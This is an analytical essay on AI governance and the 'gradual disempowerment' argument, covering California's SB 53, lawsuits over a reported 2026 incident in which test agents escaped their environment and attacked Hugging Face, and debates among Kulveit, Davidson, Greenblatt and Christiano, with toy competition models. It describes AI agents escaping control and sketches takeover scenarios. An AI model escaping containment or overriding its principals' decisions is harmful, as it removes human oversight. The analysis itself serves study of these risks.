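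*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. As a result, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One case cannot show how much lobbying usually matters, and Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto.

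In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). By mid-September, Governor Newsom had signed several other bills on chatbots and independent audits.

Congress could replace many of these laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Swenson expects Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, to press for regulation.

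A national rule reaches every American developer, but it also has to be strong enough. In the river example, replacing one state's charge of 8 with a national charge of 8 would stop firms from moving to another state, but with a national charge of 3, no firm would clean up anywhere.

### Taking developers to court

Citizens can also ask courts to apply older laws to AI. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Swenson, they want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They cite executives' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

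Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the company and its foundation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000.

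Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI much more. But a company that loses only what it gained, and only when someone catches it, still profits on average from breaking the rules. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter more than the money.

Such an order would be hard to enforce without outside monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Regulators who rely on a developer's reports cannot learn about incidents the developer has missed, and they have no equivalent of the air measurements that exposed the illegal CFC-11.

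*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. An order binding only OpenAI would put it in the position of the firm that cleans alone, though this does not excuse its conduct. The non-profits' suit avoids much of this problem by naming five companies at once, but it names no Chinese developer, and a California court would have little power over one. If the five companies stopped, the United States would face the choice that DuPont feared in the 1980s, between binding only its own producers and persuading other countries to bind theirs. It would also lack two of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. Nobody has a safer substitute for frontier AI that works as well, and the US government does not expect to gain by stopping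 alone.

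## Nominal human authority in the gradual disempowerment argument

Citizens can set goals for companies through the law only while their government answers to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken citizens' influence over government without any machine seizing power. People would still vote, own shares and hold office, but their decisions would have less and less effect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case in *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They presented an argument and no experiments, so their case depends on whether each step of the reasoning holds.

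### How people could keep their rights and lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also influence these systems by being needed, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. A company has to offer terms that workers will accept, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. Culture depends on people too, since a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out.

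AI could end companies' and states' need for people. Once machines do most work better or more cheaply, a company can grow without attracting workers and a state can grow rich without educating its people. A firm that keeps people in jobs or decisions that machines could handle then falls behind competitors that don't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same of states. The changes can also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and publicity for replacing more of them.

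People could lose influence without anyone abolishing their rights. Politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions", but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing law. Citizens could still vote, but a government that needed neither their work nor their taxes would have less reason to offer policies that benefit them. People might still grow richer as their share of influence shrank, but in the worst case they would lose even the means to stay alive.

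### What this implies about objectives

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about influence over outcomes and say little about who chooses an institution's objective. But if a state looked after its citizens only because its strength depended on them, their welfare was never its objective.

Suppose a government has a budget of 100. It spends x on schools and health and the rest on machines. Its strength is (100 − x) + k√x, where k measures how much citizens contribute.

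| Citizens' contribution (k) | Spending on citizens that makes the state strongest | Greatest possible strength | Strength if it spends 36 on citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 136 | 136 |
| 4 | 4 | 104 | 88 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 64 |

When k is 12, a government that cares only about strength spends 36 on its citizens, and so does a government that thinks its citizens deserve 36. Nobody could tell the two apart by looking at their schools. When k falls to 4, the first government cuts its spending to 4, while the second keeps spending 36 and ends up 15 per cent weaker than it could be.

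The second government still has a choice of goals if a state can survive being 15 per cent weaker than its rivals, and many states have survived much larger differences. So the claim that institutions serve people out of need does not by itself show that humans would lose their choice of goals. Kulveit and colleagues also need competition to be severe enough to eliminate institutions that would keep looking after people even when they no longer need them.

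### Shifting the burden onto the state

The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy shifts the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them, much as in a rentier state.

Suppose a household earns $40,000 in wages and receives $10,000 in benefits. If the government halves the benefits, the household loses a tenth of its income. If AI has taken the jobs and the household instead receives $50,000 in benefits, halving them takes half of its income. The household also can no longer protest by going on strike, because it has no work to withhold.

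Several people, including Jan Kulveit, replied to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

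Davidson also suggested a way to reduce the dependence. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, which they would have to invest, spending only the yearly return. A grant of $500,000 that earned 5 per cent would pay $25,000 a year without another vote. A later government could still confiscate the investments, but taking something people already own is usually harder than leaving a payment out of next year's budget.

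### Owners who keep their income

Davidson agrees that most people could lose influence as states stop needing their work. But he expects that influence to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials, not away from humans altogether. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

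The dispute is partly about what solving alignment means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks removing the danger would take something much stronger, such as AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

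Davidson objects on economic grounds that people would still own things. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and their AI systems can invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, their numbers could grow so fast that competition among them would push wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them little to spend.

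Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a representative share of a radically changing economy, and that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. A reply on his behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Other commenters pointed out that such restrictions favour rich and well-connected people but give AI no advantage over humans. This pattern supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated power.

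Anthropic's share offering has since removed the barrier for one of these companies, but its new shareholders cannot outvote its founders when they vote together. The shareholders can still spend their own returns on whatever they like, including free hearing aids. On Davidson's argument, most owners would keep a choice of goals for their own money, but only controlling owners would also choose the goals of the companies that earn it.

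### Leaders who serve their institutions

Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose power if AI did what they wanted. He estimates that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that all of them would want to keep that control. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. As a last resort, they could shelter in bunkers while AI systems competed on their behalf, then take control of the winnings.

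Kulveit argues that someone nominally in charge of an institution is often more its servant than its principal, and so rejects the picture of states and corporations as tools in the hands of a few dozen people. Suppose the chief executive of the hearing-aid company personally wants cheap devices for everyone. Lenders, investors and senior staff respond badly to anything that slows growth, and a chief executive who keeps proposing such things will not last. One who lasts may have come to want what the company needs. Kulveit thinks this mostly happens without the leader noticing.

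If that is right, it matters whom an institution's AI systems obey. If the US government's systems are loyal to the state in general, Kulveit expects people to rubber-stamp what the systems propose, leaving no human principal with real power. If the systems are loyal to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

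Davidson asked why leaders would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also asked why AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. But a goal like that can be pursued in very different ways. A system could protect people by keeping peace with a rival or by trying to win an arms race against it, and the officials who set the goal may never learn that the system chose between the two.

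The failed dismissal of Sam Altman from OpenAI partly supports Kulveit's view of leaders. But the directors gave way largely because employees threatened to leave, and AI systems that did the same work and obeyed their owner would not make that threat. By replacing people who can refuse, AI could free leaders from some of the pressures that make them serve their institutions. Leaders would then have more choice of goals and everyone else would have less, as Davidson expects.

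Leaders might also give up their power knowingly. Another of the paper's authors imagined someone accepting a century of wealth and power, after which their AI would take over and do as it pleased. If enough people took such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. The first person to accept has a real choice of goals, but accepting leaves later people with less choice. Davidson objected that this scenario requires misaligned AI, because otherwise the leader could hand power to an AI that represented their interests. The author disagreed, saying that reality can force people to trade the long term for the short term.

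### The tax office that collects for the King

Kulveit's example of authority without influence is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office. It descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money. The office still collects in the King's name, but he now has almost no say in what it charges or how the money is spent. Kulveit suggests that institutions could one day collect income in the name of humans who have just as little control over it.

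A commenter replied that kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradually. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649. Parliament's supporters overthrew James II in 1688, and his successor accepted tighter limits on the crown. George III later lost the American colonies after a dispute over taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings could see the advantage of giving up power peacefully. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be machines taking some countries by force and others surrendering, which is much closer to a conventional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

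The history does include some peaceful transfers of power. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown's estates in return for a fixed annual payment, and no British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. But earlier violence had shown what could happen to a king who resisted. Competition might deter companies in a similar way, because a board that has watched three rivals fail after putting their missions first does not need to be threatened with force to give way.

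The analogy is weaker on another point, because Parliament gained the real authority over taxes that kings lost. People still decided what the money was for, and in time many more of them had a say. The British case therefore shows authority moving from one group of humans to another, whereas Kulveit needs an example of authority that no human holds.

### Where people's goals come from

Leaders and citizens could also keep their power and use it for goals that AI had given them. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because AI systems would produce whatever people would pay for. People harmed by what they watch and read would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

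Kulveit answers that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He claims that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who live on what their posts earn, influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. AI systems with no money could influence their owners in the same way. Davidson replies that humans would own those systems and so control what they produce. The reply on Kulveit's behalf is that people already make clickbait for money, and that companies competing for attention would direct their AI to make more.

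The usual tests of a free choice would miss one way that people could lose control of their goals. After ten years of reading AI-written reports that treat growth as the only sensible aim, the hearing-aid board might no longer want a different one. Its choice would still pass the tests, because the company could survive with a different aim, the aim would change what the company did, and the board could adopt it at the next meeting.

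People have always taken their aims from the culture around them, so a goal can still be a person's own when others have influenced it. Persuasion may even have helped to end the rule of kings. Another comment on Davidson's notes suggests that some aristocrats gave up power because writers such as Voltaire had sincerely convinced them. On this account, Louis XVI's court put up with Voltaire's hostility because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI could make witty material much easier to produce. If groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content, their material might still be about as engaging as the rest, and people who could find both could choose between them on other grounds.

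### Whether personal AI advisers would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a discussion of the paper that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem if each AI system reliably served the person using it. People would ask their systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and would reject any that led to all humans losing control. Shareholders, directors and officials have strong selfish reasons to ask, so Greenblatt doesn't think they need to cooperate for some humans to stay in power. He accepts that a few people might deceive the rest and seize power.

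Kulveit replied that Greenblatt assumes leaders have more freedom than they do even today. He also doubted that AI advisers would be loyal to individuals, since developers do not seriously try to build them that way. He imagined an AI politely telling someone that only massive government reform could prevent their disempowerment, then declining to help because its overseers were loyal to that government.

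A good adviser could restore real authority to a board that has been approving proposals it did not understand. The adviser could also help the hearing-aid board notice that ten years of reports had narrowed its aims. If rivals had left the board only one workable plan, the adviser could help only by finding another plan or a way to change the rules.

The leaders of AI companies already know much of what such an adviser would tell them. Anthropic's leaders understood the case for pausing well enough to promise a pause, but still dropped the promise. More warnings would probably not have changed their minds, though a workable agreement with their rivals might have.

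Davidson thinks AI would make such agreements easier, because it could help a small number of states and companies negotiate and check on one another. But he found a serious obstacle when he tried to build the best case for the other side. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting all its training data and code, to make sure nobody had hidden anything. The other country would refuse because it would fear that the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets, and nobody could rule that out without examining the inspecting AI too.

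Leaders may also ignore good advice. One reply to Davidson asked why politicians so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson answered that advisers seem more likely to warn people about a future in which everybody dies than about one that is merely much worse than it could have been. A future in which humans have lost their choice of goals could easily be of the second kind, since people might live comfortably without that choice.

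Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, listed assumptions he thought would probably hold, including that AI systems would not lie egregiously. He argued that if these assumptions failed, the results would be catastrophic in many situations besides gradual disempowerment, so working on them directly might be better than attempting something more "systemic". One of the paper's authors agreed that honest AI is probably achievable but did not think it would be enough, because much of the harm from unethical business and mass manipulation comes from ruthless optimisation, not outright lies. An honest system could tell a company exactly how its advertising makes customers anxious, and the company might keep running the advertisements because they sell.

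### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the scenario for leaving out the people who would fight back. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying. Societies also produce feedback that slows change. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

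Jedlička expects AI to set people whose income depends on AI companies against those who have lost their jobs or their independence. Many of the second group would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. How people interpret AI would matter as much as what it does, because they may blame it for layoffs that had other causes. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives.

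This objection bears on whether people can revise a goal after they have set it. If voters force a government to protect certain jobs or slow down AI, they change what the economy is for. The lawsuit that Public Citizen and other non-profits filed in November 2026 is a small example. Davidson also expects gradual change to give people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help, and everyone would have a reason to act if they were all losing power.

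The machine-breakers mostly lost, however, and as Jedlička acknowledges, the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The writers had more success because studios still needed scripts from them. Kulveit and colleagues' main premise is that AI would remove this kind of need, so strikes would become less effective as workers gained more reason to strike. People could still vote, protest or sabotage data centres, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have AI-assisted security forces able to contain a revolt. The best time to resist may therefore be early, before most people feel much harm.

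Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent". The European Union has long protected workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's companies, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and in different ways. Some countries might keep people in charge of decisions that others had handed to machines. Whether they could continue would depend on how much weaker or poorer this made them.

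## Whether keeping humans in charge costs a competitor its place

A country or company that keeps people in charge may survive even if this puts it at some disadvantage to its rivals. But if it loses ground every year, its share of the world's wealth and power can shrink to almost nothing. In a discussion of gradual disempowerment, Greenblatt and one of his critics disagreed about whether human control sets a competitor back continually or only once.

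### Two teams

The critic proposed a model in which two teams, each made up of humans and AI systems, compete. Humans are in charge of both at the start. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The more powerful team then survives. The critic predicted that team A would survive but that its humans would no longer be in charge.

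If the teams start out equal, team B can at best tie, because team A's AI can choose any plan that team B's AI could choose, as well as plans that remove the humans. How far team B falls behind depends on how much power those extra plans bring, but under the model's survival rule even a tiny gap eliminates team B. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, how much power team B would lose relative to team A, and whether it would keep losing power.

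The two also disagreed about what staying in charge means. The critic argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will not last. Greenblatt was happy for AI to make such decisions, as long as humans ultimately got to spend the profits. He argued that if AI is aligned, team B's AI can seek power exactly as team A's does, while using a tiny fraction of its resources to keep its humans alive and letting them decide in the long run how to use the rest.

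### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's reply rests on an idea from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a similar one to gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, can be used for many purposes. Under this assumption, a board that wants to give away hearing aids could run its company as a profit-seeking rival would, and differ only in what it eventually did with the money.

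The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works because both players have the same moves and the same aim, but real competitors often differ in both.

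A competitor may be at a disadvantage if it refuses to use some of its rival's methods. If a rival gains customers by lying to them, an honest company needs another way to gain as many. Humans also have to protect their bodies from weapons such as engineered viruses, which don't harm machines. And a competitor can move faster if it never stops to ask whether it will regret its strategy.

A rival might also want growth for its own sake. Suppose a new market will bring $100 million to whichever company spends more on factories. A board that wants the money for free hearing aids would never spend more than $100 million, because it would have nothing left to give away. A rival that wants to be the largest might spend $150 million. Two companies that wanted money could agree to build less, but this rival would have little reason to agree.

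Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, saw a conflict between deferring to people and competing well. People make mistakes, and they may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Those limits will hold back an AI that respects their wishes, while an unaligned AI can exploit them. Christiano replied that people don't have to choose the strategy. They could tell an AI to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits, instead of telling it to start a car company.

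Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described AI that served much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. Dai thought Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that the AI was safe and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant what people would want after reflection, even if they could not yet tell which resources would help them. This could make the AI competitive, but people would then have to trust its judgement about what they would want. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that real authority can easily pass to a trusted agent.

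### The price of a month's delay

Greenblatt also considered what happens if nobody has solved alignment yet. In his example, company B wants its humans to stay in control and company A does not care. Company B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind company A to three months ahead.

Company B then spends a month on safety work that company A skips. Its lead now lies between −4 and +2 months. Only two of those six months are positive, so its chance of being ahead falls to 1/3. If the month's work has a 1/2 chance of solving alignment, and the leading company takes everything, the chance that company B's humans end up in control is

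1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

If alignment had already been solved, their chance would have been about 1/2.

How much the delay matters depends on how close the race is. If the lead could be up to 12 months either way, a month's delay would cut company B's chance of being ahead only from 50 to 46 per cent. Its humans would then have a 23 per cent chance of ending up in control.

If company A also delayed by a month, neither company would lose its place. Suppose each had a 1/2 chance of solving alignment and used the solution to keep its humans in control. Some humans would then stay in control half the time instead of a sixth, and company B's own chance would rise to 1/4. Greenblatt noted that the companies could in principle coordinate this way if company A's people cared about control.

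He described the month's delay as a one-time setback, after which aligned AI could compete on equal terms. The critic expected such setbacks to recur, because even an AI that does what its users want might offer to build them a successor that would help them win but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If the risks were independent, people who accepted seven such offers would have about a 48 per cent chance of still being in control. People who refused might fall behind each time.

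Greenblatt thought one success might be enough, because AI systems that wanted to preserve human power would help align their successors. Neither he nor the critic had data on how the effort needed to check successive systems would change.

### Single and lasting costs

Suppose two teams start with equal resources, and team B loses a fraction c relative to team A in every period. After n periods, team B's share of the total is

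(1 − c)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − c)ⁿ).

The table compares a loss of 2 per cent in every period with a single loss of 10 per cent at the start.

| Periods | Team B's share after one 10% loss | Team B's share with a 2% loss every period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 49% |
| 10 | 47% | 45% |
| 50 | 47% | 27% |
| 100 | 47% | 12% |
| 200 | 47% | 2% |

By the sixth period, the small lasting loss has already cost team B more than the single large one.

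Team B could still become very rich. If team A grows by 10 per cent a period and team B by 7.8 per cent, after 100 periods team B has about 1,800 times what it started with, but only 12 per cent of the total. That may be plenty for giving away hearing aids but far too little for team B to defend itself if team A attacks.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) makes a similar argument about everyone who owns capital. If they lose 1 per cent of the value they own to independent AI systems in each round of investment, their share of the economy would shrink geometrically, to about 37 per cent of its original size after 100 rounds.

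The essay predicts that some of the surplus will leak away from owners because they cannot tell how much a new kind of business will earn. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all the surplus as rent. A landlord who let the same land to a factory owner could not judge the factory's profits as well, so the factory owner kept more of them. The essay points out that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, yet lost most of their relative power within one or two centuries.

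However, the factory owners who replaced the aristocrats were also human. Humans as a whole would lose their share only if AI systems kept wealth for themselves, and the essay acknowledges that companies have little direct economic incentive to build AI that is independent of human wishes. Some of the wealth might also flow back to humans. If taxes returned 0.5 per cent of AI-held capital in each round, the human share would settle at a third instead of falling towards zero.

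Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument for the opposite outcome, in which nobody's share changes. If everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's capital grows at the same rate. This is strategy stealing applied to investment, and it would leave existing inequality in place indefinitely.

Equal returns would break with the past. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with an endowment's size. Piketty attributes this to larger funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments. AI might make good management cheap enough for everyone, but people would still differ in how much they saved. If two equally rich owners both earn 10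 per cent a year, and one gives away 2 per cent of their own wealth each year, that owner will have about 14 per cent of the combined wealth after a century.

### Which ends are cheap to keep

Some recurring costs do no more lasting damage than a single loss. Suppose two teams each start with 100 and earn 10 per cent a period, and team B spends 1 at the end of each period on looking after its people. In the long run team B ends up 10 per cent behind team A, just as if it had made a single payment of 10 at the start. The payments matter less and less because they stay the same while the teams grow. If team B's people instead want a constant share of its growing wealth, the team keeps falling further behind.

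Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 per cent of the world's output, and expected that share to fall as AI grew the economy. Another participant replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would cost closer to 100 per cent of current output. Growth would shrink that share too, so supporting people may be hardest early on, when it takes a larger share of the resources that a rival could spend on growing faster.

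The same participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One pays $5,000 for a person and $5,000 for five AI workers, while the other pays for ten AI workers. If the person does as much as one AI worker, the first company gets six workers' output each month for the price of ten. Greenblatt accepted that people might quickly lose their jobs, but argued that some humans could still keep control and cheaply support the rest. The participant worried that a country that supported its citizens might then lose to one that spent everything on power. Duvenaud similarly told Wiblin that competition could create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned.

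| End | What it costs a competitor |
|---|---|
| Deciding what the winnings are finally for | Almost nothing, if AI is aligned |
| Feeding and housing a fixed number of people | A similar amount every period, which becomes a smaller share as the economy grows |
| Living standards that rise with the economy | A steady share of resources every period |
| Human approval of every decision | Delay every period, which matters more as rivals get faster |
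| Jobs that AI could do more cheaply | Extra wages every period |
| Refusing to deceive or exploit people | Whatever rivals gain by doing so, every period |
| Leaving a forest standing | What the land and timber could have earned |

These costs determine how far a competitor falls behind, but not whether it survives. Like the firms that outlive profit maximisers, a competitor can bear a lasting cost if it also has a lasting advantage that rivals cannot copy.

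### Ends that wait for the rivalry to stop

A competitor can avoid many of these disadvantages by postponing its goals. The hearing-aid board could maximise profit for now and plan to give devices away once no rival threatened the company. Until then, the company would behave just as it would under a board that wanted only profit, so the board's authority over the company's goals would be nominal.

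The board might never stop waiting. Suppose it has $100 million and can earn 10 per cent a year. Each year it can give away hearing aids, or wait and give away 10 per cent more the next. If it cares only about the total number, and prices do not change, it will always prefer to wait, and nobody will ever get one. Some goals also have deadlines. A person who cannot hear today may be dead in fifty years, and a company that clears a forest to get ahead cannot restore it as soon as it has won.

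If the board wanted to equip ten million people, it could commit to a date on which it would spend everything and close the company. The company would lose its place in the market, but it would no longer need one because the board would have achieved its aim. A government that wants to keep its citizens safe cannot do the same, because they will need protection the following year too.

Spending early can also be a mistake. If humans spent half their resources on themselves at the start while an equally rich AI saved everything, the AI would have two-thirds of what remained and could keep that share even if both competed equally well afterward. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage for AI that cares more about the long term. Wei Dai replied that people could still lose much of the future's potential value if, on reflection, they would have wanted to save more. Christiano shared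 some of this worry and added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Nobody knows how long people would have to wait for a rivalry to end. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one reader imagined local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be first to commit to demands they could not withdraw. Governments with less capable diplomats might also reject any complicated deal, fearing it would eventually disempower them.

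Meanwhile, the people who planned to stop competing would retire or die. Their successors would probably owe their positions to being good at winning, and some might come to value growth for its own sake. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures would stop having to keep people productive, and the successors' values could then drift further. By the time the company had beaten its rivals, its board might see no reason to give away hearing aids.

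An AI could preserve the company's original aim by refusing to let later boards change it, even if hearing loss had become curable and the money could do more good elsewhere. If the AI instead obeyed whoever was in charge, the founders would have given up years of helping people for a plan that their successors could drop.
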